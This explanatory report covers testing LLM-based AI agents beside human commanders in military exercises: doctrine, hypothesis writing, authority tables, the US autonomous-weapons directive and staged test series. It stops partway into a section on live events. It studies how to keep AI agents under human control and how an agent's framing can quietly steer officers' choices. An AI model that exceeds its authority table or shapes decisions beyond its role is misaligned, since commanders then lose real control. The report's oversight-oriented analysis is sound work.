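# Testing AI agents alongside human commanders in joint military exercises

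## What is being tested, and how a military exercise works

A military exercise is a simulated operation that armed forces hold mainly to train or rehearse. Armed forces now also use exercises to test AI agents, both in the headquarters where commanders plan and in the vehicles and aircraft that carry out the plans. The organisers want to know whether the software works alongside human commanders, and whether written military procedure, which assumes that people do the planning, still applies once the software is in use.

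### AI agents in headquarters and in vehicles

An AI agent is software that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, using tools and memory, without step-by-step instructions. Agents are now usually built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The model takes in the goal and the situation, plans some steps, calls outside tools (a database, a search, a piece of code), checks the results against the goal, and repeats the process if they fall short. It also keeps a memory of what it has already tried. Older military software could raise an alarm when an object crossed a line, but only if a programmer had specified the line in advance. An agent can accept a new goal in plain language partway through an operation.

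Davidovic, a philosopher, thinks this freedom makes some agents unfit for lethal work. If the software chooses which sensors to consult and how to read them, the officer who approves the result is judging a picture the software composed. An exercise can test part of that worry, because controllers can plant an error in the picture and see whether anyone catches it.

Agents under test do two different jobs. Headquarters agents help a staff understand a situation and plan, while vehicle agents steer a truck, boat or aircraft. African Lion 2026, the largest US-led exercise in Africa, had something close to both. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), officers in an operations centre at Agadir, Morocco, worked with Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts battlefield data and ranks it for commanders. Hundreds of miles away, an operator clicked on a destination and a vehicle called ULTRA,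 from the start-up Overland AI, found its own way across the desert. A human operator controlled its machine gun remotely. Maven, as CBS News describes it, is a borderline case of an agent, because soldiers used a language model to question the data in plain English, which is closer to a very good search engine than to software pursuing a goal.

A vehicle agent's failures tend to be visible, such as a truck driven into a ditch. A headquarters agent produces a plan, and what happens next depends on whether the people reading it trust it too much or too little. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, therefore treat operators' reliance on the software as part of its performance. They distinguish the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system (the agents together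 with their operators and the organisation around them). Testers can examine a model alone in a laboratory, but they need a staffed headquarters to observe the deployed system.

### Joint command, staffs and courses of action

A joint force combines two or more services, such as an army and an air force, under one commander. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a task, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the US military. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December on the timetable for setting it up.

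In command and control, a commander and staff direct forces by understanding the situation, planning, giving orders and adjusting. The commander makes the decisions, and staff officers do the reading, calculations and drafting. A joint staff has numbered sections: J-1 for personnel, J-2 for intelligence, J-3 for operations, J-4 for logistics, J-5 for plans and J-6 for communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff number their manuals to match, so the 4-0 series covers logistics. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Task Force Headquarters* added three optional sections, including one for training.

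In a hypothetical case, a joint headquarters is running a campaign from three air bases when a missile craters the runway and burns the fuel store at one of them. The J-2 section works out what the enemy could hit next, and J-4 counts the remaining fuel. J-3 must decide by evening which flights to cancel, because the tankers (aircraft that refuel others in the air) and the transport aircraft now have to share the two remaining runways.

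The staff then offers the commander courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the commander's aim. In the invented case, one plan would move every tanker to a distant base and keep the fighters flying, but half the cargo deliveries would be lost. Another would fly in engineers to repair the runway, with fewer fighter missions for two days. The commander picks one or asks for a mixture, and the staff turns it into orders.

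In this invented headquarters, an AI agent now reads the damage report, queries the fuel and aircraft databases, re-plans the refuelling and airlift, and presents courses of action to the J-3 and J-4 officers. The agent speeds up this work, but it also changes how the headquarters operates. Richard and colleagues use a scheme from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, who describe any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. They argue that agents change all three at once, often without anyone having chosen the change. For example, a J-4 officer used to telephone the air base to ask about fuel. Now that the agent reads the figure from a database, the officer no longer calls and doesn't hear whatever else base staff would have mentioned.

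### The Agent Network

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched a programme of headquarters agents called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy of January 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision, and it promises rigorous testing. MeriTalk lists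 operational planning, targeting and decision-making among the network's uses.

The agents would run in software that headquarters staff already use. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the same office, described the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven. All the US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it from intelligence and operations data into logistics, readiness and budgets. The agents would therefore start by working across intelligence (J-2) and operations (J-3), with logistics (J-4) data added later.

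The real system most similar to the invented refuelling agent is probably Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which is used for logistics. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, described it to a House subcommittee as "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also mentioned an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative that his office is developing with European Command, but gave no performance figures for either.

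Outsiders and some insiders have doubts. Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents the department had already deployed through GenAI.mil, its general AI portal. A defence intelligence official cited in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) expected that governing all the agents would be nearly impossible. In the same article, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, objects in principle. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (roughly, a word fragment), so Sikka argues that it will invent answers to any task that needs more computing.

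The objection applies only to what the model works out by itself. Re-planning tanker flights looks like the kind of task it covers, because the number of possible schedules grows very rapidly as aircraft are added, but an agent can pass the scheduling problem to an ordinary optimisation program and use its answer. Evaluators then need to check whether the agent described the problem correctly to that program, and an exercise gives them a way to do so.

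### One exercise, from planning conference to final report

A large joint exercise that runs for a week or two can take a year or more to prepare. US planners usually work through a series of conferences. At the initial conference, the commander of the headquarters to be trained states the training objectives, and the planners settle dates, participants and scope. At the main conference, they work on the scenario, the computer simulation that will move imaginary aircraft and ships, and a master list of events, each with a time and a recipient. At the final conference, they settle any remaining issues. Technicians then load the databases and connect the networks, and the staff rehearses.

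Planners who include an agent also need permission to run it on military networks, and they need to start seeking it early. At a conference covered by Defense One, Stanley called such approvals a clear bottleneck and said the full process, from a first call for proposals to permission to operate, "could be 18 months". A team that first raises the matter at the main planning conference may arrive at the exercise with an agent it cannot connect.

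Four groups of people take part in the play:

- The training audience is the commander and staff who are there to practise.
- Exercise control, also called the white cell, runs the scenario, supplies simulated events and rules on outcomes. Some of its members answer the telephone as the higher, lower and neighbouring headquarters.
- The opposing force is the people, and sometimes software, who play the enemy.
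- Observers sit with the staff and record what it does. In many US exercises they coach it too, which suits training and spoils measurement.

Suppose the opposing force fires missiles at the invented air base at six o'clock on the second morning. Exercise control rules that two of them got through and sends the headquarters a damage report. If the simulation cannot represent a burning fuel store, a controller announces the loss instead, which is known as white carding. The J-4 officers and the agent begin to re-plan. An observer records when the staff learned of the damage, when the first course of action appeared, who changed it and why. At noon the commander chooses a course of action. Exercise control enters the choice into the simulation, and by evening it is clear whether the fighters have enough fuel.

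When play ends, the participants hold an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they planned, what happened, why, and what to change. Analysts keep working through logs and notes, often for weeks, before the final report goes to the commander and to the offices responsible for training, equipment and procedures. According to Stanley's statement, data from live exercises is also used in Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together.

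### Exercise, demonstration, experiment, operational test

Military personnel often use these terms loosely, and one event can include several of these activities. Each activity supports different conclusions.

| Event | Purpose | Who runs it | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | To train or rehearse a force | The commander and the exercise staff | Whether this staff met its training objectives |
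| Demonstration | To show that a system can do something | The developer or the office sponsoring it | That it worked at least once, in conditions its backers chose |
| Experiment | To find out whether a change causes an effect | Analysts who design a comparison | Whether the agent made the difference, in the conditions they tried |
| Operational test | To assess whether a system is effective and suitable when typical users employ it in realistic conditions | A test organisation independent of the developer | Whether that version of the system is effective and suitable |

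More than a dozen contractors demonstrated products during the African Lion exercise and collected soldiers' opinions, CBS News reported. US law, by contrast, largely bars a contractor's employees from the operational testing of its own major system, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

An officer at African Lion said his team took three minutes to make a decision in a drill, and that five years ago it "might have taken two or three hours". This shows that a decision can be made in three minutes, but not how much of the saving came from the software, because the officer was comparing the drill with his memory of other years, probably with other people and equipment. An experiment would have given the same problem to a staff without Maven, and somebody would have judged whether the fast decision was also a good one. The same caution applies to a lieutenant's estimate, in the same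 report, that two robots had replaced about 40 soldiers in one exercise.

The decision to buy or deploy a system depends on more than a favourable operational test. Richard and colleagues distinguish three steps. Testing produces data, and evaluation assesses the data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that assessment together with need, cost and schedule.

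### Why trainers and testers pull against each other

Running an agent trial inside a training exercise is cheap because the exercise already provides the headquarters, the enemy and the scenario. It also brings together people with different aims.

Training the staff can conflict with testing the agent. The training commander may have several hundred people for one week and must give each of them useful practice. If the agent crashes on Monday morning, it makes sense for the commander to switch it off and have the staff carry on by hand. A tester would rather leave it broken for a while, to learn how long the staff take to notice and whether they can still plan without it. Trainers also want fresh problems every day, while testers would like the same air base hit again, with and without the agent and with as little else changed as possible. If the staff overlook the damage report altogether,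 a good trainer drops a hint so that they can practice solving the problem, but this interferes with the test because the oversight is itself a result.

Controlled conditions are therefore hard to get, and permission to fail may be harder. Someone senior has to accept beforehand that the headquarters may lose the battle, or that the agent may prove useless, in front of the people who paid for the exercise. Without that assurance, officers have good reason to quietly fix the agent's bad plan and brief it as a success. When training and testing conflict during the exercise, training will usually take priority because the commander controls the schedule. Testers do better to agree in advance which hours and events are reserved for testing.

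The procedures being tested come from doctrine and from concepts. Doctrine is the officially published set of principles and procedures for using the forces that exist today. In the United States it is official advice, and the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*. A concept is a written proposal for how forces might fight in future, not yet accepted as doctrine. A headquarters where software drafts the first version of every plan would begin as a concept, and its proponents would have to say what they expect it to do better before an exercise could prove them wrong.

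## Turning doctrine into a question an exercise can answer

The claim that an agent will help commanders decide faster is too vague for an exercise to disprove. Before booking a headquarters, a planner has to find the written procedure that the agent would affect, state what should change when the staff use the agent, and record which results would count against that prediction.

### The layers of written doctrine

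Joint publications are the top layer of US doctrine. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them for forces from more than one service, and they are broad. A joint publication on logistics explains who is responsible for fuel in a campaign, but it doesn't tell a J-4 officer whom to call at night. Each service writes its own manuals, which should agree with the joint ones. Below the manuals are tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is an arrangement of forces in relation to one another, a technique is one accepted way of doing a job, and a procedure is a fixed sequence of steps. Finally, each headquarters keeps its own standing procedures for matters such as who signs a fuel request.

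Standing procedures are the easiest layer of doctrine to test because they name people and steps. Broad principles take more work. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski describes mission command as the backbone of the US Army's approach to command. Under mission command, subordinates who understand the commander's intent act on their own initiative when orders arrive late or incomplete. Ropelewski fears that officers who rely too heavily on algorithmic recommendations will lose that initiative. As a proxy for initiative, observers can count how often a team abandons the agent's plan after a late report invalidates it. Whether that proxy is fair is a judgement, which the planners ought to defend in writing before the exercise.

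Doctrine can also change while a series of tests is under way. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. In current practice, a person initiates them. Trials of a targeting agent in March and May would therefore have had different baselines, and because the revised text isn't public, an outside reviewer couldn't have checked how much they differed. A test plan should name the edition of every publication it relies on and include a copy of the headquarters' standing procedures from the week of the test.

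### Stating the task, the conditions and the standard

The Universal Joint Task List is the US military's catalogue of what joint forces may have to do, from national strategy down to tactics. Each entry describes an activity, such as supplying fuel across a theatre of war, but does not specify the method, which is left to doctrine, or the unit, which the commander chooses. The same entry therefore applies to staffs with or without an AI agent.

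Planners add conditions, which are features of the surroundings that make the task easier or harder, such as weather, enemy action or the state of the runways. They also add standards, each of which combines a measure (say, hours until a plan is ready) with a criterion, the value that counts as good enough. Commanders choose the tasks essential to their own missions and set the criteria, so two headquarters can hold the same task to different standards.

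The planners of the invented refuelling trial write their task in this form:

- **Task:** re-plan air refuelling and airlift after the loss of an air base.
- **Conditions:** the enemy has closed one of three bases and burned its fuel store; tankers and transport aircraft share the remaining runways; networks and telephones work.
- **Standard:** within two hours of the damage report, the staff produces at least one executable course of action. In an executable plan, every flight has an aircraft, a crew, enough fuel and a runway slot.

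They also copy out one step from the fictional headquarters' standing procedures. Before any course of action goes to J-3, a J-4 officer must telephone each base and confirm how much fuel it has.

### Changing the agent or changing the doctrine

A planner can test the agent by holding doctrine fixed. In the invented case, every team would make the telephone call, but only some would have the agent. The planner can instead test the doctrine by giving every team the agent and requiring only some to make the call. This second test shows how much the call helps once an agent reads the fuel database.

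If an exercise adds the agent and drops the telephone call at the same time, the headquarters can't tell how much time each change saved. Suppose that teams with neither change take 90 minutes to produce a plan, and teams with both take 50. If the calls normally take 25 minutes, a staff with no agent could have saved 25 of those 40 minutes by skipping them. The headquarters might then buy software when it could have had most of the gain by removing the call from its procedure.

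Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a short paper on doctrine, warns against layering new technology onto an outdated way of fighting. Its precedent is the tank, which mattered once armies combined it with other arms. On this view, a trial under the old procedures will underrate the agent, much as a trial of tanks at walking pace behind infantry would have underrated tanks. That is a good reason not to scrap an agent after one disappointing trial under existing doctrine. Planners can still change one thing at a time by following the first two groups of teams with a third that uses both the agent and the new procedure. Comparing each group with the next then separates the agent's contribution from the procedure's.

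An agent is harder to hold fixed than a radio. The developer may update the underlying model within days. Davidovic points out that an agent with a memory can respond differently to situations that look identical to an observer, because it draws on what it has already seen. By the last problem of a trial, the teams may be using a noticeably different agent from the one they started with. Testers can freeze the model, instructions and tools, and clear the memory before each problem. But if the real headquarters would let the memory build up, clearing it makes the test better controlled but less like real use.

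### Writing the hypothesis

Richard Kass, an analyst who worked with the US Army's operational testers, set out the standard method in his book *The Logic of Warfighting Experiments*. He begins with the hypothesis that if a unit uses the new capability (A), then its effectiveness will increase (B). In his 2008 article *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, Kass argues that every question about military innovation can take this if-then form, because commanders need to know what to change to get a better result.

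The sentence usually needs narrowing. In slides from 2009, the US Army Test and Evaluation Command distinguished hypotheses at three levels: a broad capability, something an experiment can measure, and a statistical statement. Applied to the invented trial, they would read as follows:

- **Capability:** if a joint headquarters uses the agent, then it will sustain its air campaign after losing a base.
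- **Experiment:** if a staff team uses the agent under the current standing procedures, then it will produce an executable course of action sooner.
- **Statistics:** let D be the median time without the agent minus the median time with it. The analysts try to reject H₀: D ≤ 30 minutes in favour of H₁: D > 30 minutes.

Thirty minutes is the smallest saving that the invented headquarters thinks would justify running the agent. A trial could confirm the statistical statement but leave the capability claim unresolved, since a campaign can fail for many reasons unrelated to how long refuelling plans take.

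Kass lists four requirements for a valid experiment and illustrates them with a two-day exercise. A unit uses its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, and the experimenters count the targets it detects.

**The unit must be able to use the new capability.** Kass considers it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the capability wasn't ready, either because the software failed or because the players had too little training. If a refuelling team first sees the agent on the morning of the trial, the results will mostly reflect the team's inexperience with it.

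**The experimenters must be able to detect a change.** If detections vary widely from hour to hour for other reasons, they can't distinguish a real improvement from that variation. They can reduce the variation by making the problems more uniform and the measurements more consistent, or they can collect more observations.

**Experimenters must be able to isolate the reason for a change in results.** If operators get new sensors on the second day and make more detections, the improvement might come from the sensors or from practice on the first day. Likewise, if a staff re-plans its tankers by hand on Monday and does better with an agent on Tuesday, the cause might be the agent or Monday's practice. The usual remedies are to vary the order, assign people at random or run a control group.

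**The results must relate to actual operations.** That calls for real operators, a realistic scenario and an enemy who reacts.

Kass thinks no single event can fully meet all four, because each works against the others. A free-playing enemy, for example, makes an event realistic but also makes every run different. He would put control first when experimenters expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and realism first when they expect a large effect and want to know whether it holds in the field with typical units. Saving half an hour on a two-hour job, among teams of uneven ability, looks closer to a small effect than a large one. The invented trial therefore gives up a good deal of realism, and its planners will need other, more realistic events to make up for that.

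### The authority table

The phrase "uses the agent" in the hypothesis is vague without an authority table, which lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may not do. The table records what the agent is allowed to do, which is often less than what it can do. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but operators reportedly still decide whether to attack.

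To write the table, planners go through the task action by action and ask who has authority over each one under current doctrine, what harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could undo it in time. Approval should come from a named post, because if the table lists only "a human" as the approver, everyone can assume that somebody else approved. The table also needs a rule that the agent treats the lack of an answer as a refusal, for example when the J-4 duty officer is asleep or on another call.

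This is the table for the invented agent:

| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Read the fuel, aircraft and runway databases | Alone |
| Run the scheduling program and draft courses of action | Alone |
| Discard a possible course of action | Alone, but the agent must log the option and its reason where staff can read them |
| Send a query to an air base | With approval from the J-4 duty officer |
| Reserve fuel or parking space at another base | With approval from the J-4 duty officer |
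| Move a flight below the priority the commander gave it | With approval from the J-3 director |
| Send orders to flying units | May not |
| Cancel a medical evacuation flight | May not |
| Propose or rank targets | May not |

The invented headquarters enforces the last three rows through access rights as far as it can. For instance, the agent has no account on the system that sends orders, so it can't launch a tanker by misreading an instruction. Supervising the agent during play is a separate job, and supervisors can check its actions against the table.

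### What the weapons directive requires

Weapons come under stricter rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The services must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and provide doctrine and training for them. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

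Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, don't need this review. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

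The January 2023 version still appears to be in force. A June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new edition seems to have followed.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons, so the refuelling agent falls outside it. Its definition of "fielding" also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An armed prototype can therefore appear in an exercise without approval for fielding, although it may already have needed approval for formal development. The exercise may supply evidence for the later fielding review, in which officials must verify that doctrine, training and controls have been shown to let operators exercise judgement.

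Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify headquarters agents that help choose targets, since those definitions deal with weapon systems rather than the planning that precedes them. The invented table avoids most of this problem by barring the agent from proposing or ranking targets. But a tanker plan still partly determines which strikes take place, because fighters can't reach distant targets unless they can refuel.

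Outside the directive, testing depends largely on whether anyone turns principles into requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets that the department had issued in a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their projects' requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish how common the problem is. But it does illustrate why testers want specific requirements, since they can check whether an agent sent a query without approval but can't easily test a general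 commitment to oversight.

### Advise, recommend, orchestrate

Scale AI proposes writing graded levels of authority for agents into doctrine. It finds phrases such as "human in the loop" too generic and suggests three models of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. The level would depend on the function, the level of command and the consequences of a mistake. Planning, logistics and the merging of surveillance data could take more machine support sooner, while lethal or politically sensitive functions would need more human judgement and legal assurance. A well-connected headquarters could use more sophisticated agents than a unit under jamming, which would need simpler tools and a clear fallback. Scale also wants exercises to regularly produce tables of authority and updated procedures.

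Scale sells such systems to the military, so it has a commercial interest in doctrine that gives them a role. The proposal is still useful, mainly because it ties authority to a particular function instead of to the agent as a whole. Its weakness is that it names the three grades without defining them. One planner might say the refuelling agent advises when it warns that a base will run out of fuel by Thursday, recommends when it ranks three plans, and orchestrates when it sends instructions to units or to other software, but another planner could define the grades differently.

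Davidovic's argument, though about lethal uses rather than logistics, suggests a deeper objection. A grade describes who makes the final choice, but much of the judgement may happen earlier. The agent splits the commander's goal into smaller goals, decides which of them matter most, and decides when to consult a person. Even if programmers write rules about when to ask, a language model still has to interpret them. "Recommend" could therefore describe an agent that lays out five plans with their drawbacks or one that offers a single plan with a green tick beside it. The officer has the same formal authority in both cases but far less influence in the second.

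Her minimum test for human control is whether an ordinary explanation of the outcome would include a person's judgement. Testers can apply a similar test to the refuelling agent. After each problem, they could switch off the screen, ask the J-3 officer to explain the choice, and compare the answer with the agent's text. They could also show different teams the same options in different orders. If officers tend to choose whichever option appears first, the display is influencing their choices, whatever grade the table assigns. The grades would still be useful as row labels, provided nobody treats them as evidence of control.

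### Fixing pass and fail before play

Planners should write down the criteria for success before the exercise begins, because almost any result can look like a success afterwards. Suppose an agent makes no difference, and analysts examine eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will show an improvement is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. An honest analyst who picks out the most interesting result could then report an improvement that isn't real.

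Money adds to the temptation to change the criteria after an exercise. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, Hegseth's initiative to speed up the adoption of robotic systems. They wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". If an exercise can end a programme, its sponsors have a strong incentive to respond to a poor result on speed by arguing that speed didn't matter and that the soldiers liked the system.

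The planners must also decide in advance which attempts count. The Army Test and Evaluation Command judges a hypothesis by asking three questions: did A occur, did B occur, and was B due to A? Here A is the team's use of the agent, so if the agent crashes for an hour or the team ignores it, A has only partly occurred. Dropping those attempts would make the agent look better than it would in war, when a headquarters can't discard the times it fails. In the invented trial, the planners keep those attempts in the agent's results and report separately on the attempts where it worked and the team used it.

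The trial has 24 planning problems and six staff teams, each with two officers from J-3, two from J-4 and one from J-2. The problems differ in which base the enemy hits, how much fuel remains, the weather and which flights have priority. People with no connection to the developer write them, and the developer doesn't see them beforehand. Every team attempts all 24, four a day for six days, with a two-hour limit on each. Each team uses the agent on 12 problems and works without it on the other 12, and each problem goes to three teams with the agent and three without. That makes 144 attempts, half of them with the agent.

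In six of the problems, controllers plant a false figure in the fuel database that overstates the fuel at one base. The controllers who play the base staff give the true figure to anyone who telephones. The standing procedure requires this call, so a careful team should find the error with or without the agent. These problems account for 36 attempts, 18 of them with the agent.

Before the first problem, the planners sign four criteria:

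1. **Speed:** the analysts can reject the statement that the agent saves 30 minutes or less at the median. An attempt that produces no executable plan counts as the full two hours.
2. **Quality:** at least as many of the 72 attempts with the agent as of the 72 without it end in an executable plan.
3. **Errors:** teams with the agent pass on the false fuel figure in no more than three of their 18 attempts.
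4. **Authority:** the agent takes no action that the authority table forbids, and none without an approval that the table requires.

The agent passes if it meets all four criteria. It fails if it misses the quality, errors or authority criterion, however much time it saves. If it misses only the speed criterion, it fails if the data show that the true saving is 30 minutes or less; otherwise the result is inconclusive. The planners can correct a badly worded criterion during the week, as long as they record the change and the reason for it before anyone compares the two sets of attempts.

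## Staging the series, from tabletop to live joint exercise

The hypothetical refuelling trial can test whether an agent saves half an hour in a controlled headquarters, but not whether it copes with a jammed network or an ally's fuel records. Planners therefore spread these questions over a series of events, starting with the cheapest, and decide after each one whether the agent is ready for the next.

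### Why planners combine methods

The usual reasoning for staging a series comes from GUIDEx, a guide to defence experimentation. Defence scientists from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote it through a research partnership called The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). Kass was one of them, and the guide uses the four requirements for a valid experiment that he lists. Four of its 14 principles concern campaigns, planned sequences of activities that build on one another, according to opanalytics.ca's *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses*. A campaign should combine studies, observations and experiments, and planners should revise their statement of the problem as results come in. They also need several methods, because each method meets some of the four requirements better than others.

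Analysts can isolate causes by running one problem hundreds of times in a computer simulation while changing a single detail, but the simulation replaces people with code. A live exercise has real people and real weather, but it happens once. Analysts can use each to correct the other if they measure the same thing in both. They might simulate many versions of a problem, pick the few where the agent seems to matter most, run those with people, and then adjust the simulation to match what the people did.

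In the invented case, the simulation allows J-4 officers five minutes to read each plan and predicts a saving of 40 minutes. In the headquarters, they take 20 minutes. The corrected simulation predicts a saving of 25 minutes, less than the 30 that the headquarters wants.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Rough cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Which decisions an agent would affect, and where authority is unclear | Whether the agent works | A room and a few dozen people for a day or so | Every few weeks |
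| Computer simulation | How plans turn out across many versions of a problem | How officers would use the plans | Months to build and check the model, then little per run | Hundreds of runs in a night |
| Simulated headquarters | Whether a staff plans faster or better with the agent | Whether plans survive real equipment, weather and networks | Dozens of officers and controllers for a week | Several times a year |
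| Live single-service event | Whether the agent works on one service's equipment in the field | Whether it can handle other services' data and priorities | Hundreds or thousands of troops for days or weeks | Every month or two if small, yearly if large |
| Live joint event | Whether it works across several services' systems | Why the result came out as it did, since there is seldom a second run | Thousands of people and a year of planning | About once a year |
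| Coalition event | Whether allies will share data with the agent and accept its plans | The same, with even more causes to separate | The cost of a joint event, plus agreements on sharing data | Once a year or less |

These estimates are rough, but the differences between them are large. The US Army's Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, occupied about 10,000 people for ten days, or about 100,000 person-days, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026). The invented headquarters trial uses 30 officers for six days, or 180 person-days, so the Army could run more than 500 such trials with the same number of person-days.

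### Tabletop discussions

Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario instead of playing it out. The Army held one about AI agents at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part for half a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an enemy in a future Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the event as more like a seminar than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, and officers and officials asked questions.

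During the discussion, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, none of which was a product. The most important is a good question for later stages: how much risk to accept from agents, and whether they should have more freedom in a crisis than in peacetime. His staff began work on a "risk acceptance continuum". For the invented refuelling agent, the equivalent would be an authority table with a second column for days when the telephones are down.

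The organisers had asked the companies which existing AI tools could help, and many of those companies sell such tools, so the session was unlikely to conclude that the Army should do without agents. The first real chance for a tool to fail comes after the session. The Army planned to give some of the suggested tools to two cyber defence units, and Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reported that laboratory pilots of 30 to 90 days could come before formal procurement.

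### Computer simulation

In 2024, Chinese military researchers led by Jia Chenxing, at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, published work on an AI commander for simulated joint campaigns. The software makes the top-level decisions in large war games, because senior commanders rarely have time to play hundreds of them. The researchers gave it an adjustable personality and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does. Analysts can use it to repeat a whole campaign many times without a senior commander, but the results depend on how closely its decisions resemble a real commander's. More simulation can't establish that resemblance, so someone has to compare the software's choices with those of officers facing the same problems.

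A US program called COA-GPT has a narrower task, writing courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo language model excerpts from doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of units. The simulated force had to cross a river and seize an objective. It gained ten points for each unit that advanced across a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units that retreated or died.

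For each version of the program, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert and beat the earlier AI methods. But the game is mostly deterministic, according to the paper, so ten runs of one plan give much the same result, and the effective sample size for each version is closer to five than 50.

Human feedback raised the scores, but the researchers gave the same two instructions each time. They told the program to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, and to split most of its ground forces and attack the enemy's artillery. Some of the improvement therefore came from a person who already knew a good plan. The enemy was also easy to predict, since its ground units went to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

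COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human expert steered units throughout. The experiment gave the Army a reason to try the program with officers, but it provided little evidence of how well the plans would work against an enemy who adapts.

### People in a simulated headquarters

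At this stage, as in the invented refuelling trial, real officers work in a headquarters while software and controllers simulate everything outside it. Armed forces already own much of the equipment because they use it for training. *Discovery Experimentation Campaign*, by Numrich and Woods, suggests also using it to judge a new technology's military value or to revise tactics. The US Air Force's DASH series uses a similar setup to compare staffs with and without software.

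In the simulation, controllers can reset the clock to six in the morning and repeat the same attack on an air base, which makes fair comparison possible. But someone has typed in the data, so every fuel figure arrives complete and on time, whereas a clerk at a real base may record Tuesday's delivery on Thursday. An agent that depends on the database will therefore look better in the simulated headquarters than it would in the field. Planting errors in the data only partly corrects for this, because planners can plant only the errors they think of.

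### Live events with one service, several services and allies

Live events add equipment, distance and weather. The Army's Ivy Sting series shows how to add them gradually. The 4th Infantry Division ran the series to try out Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines radios, computers, shared data and applications for directing a force. AI tools run on NGC2, though the system as a whole isn't an AI agent.

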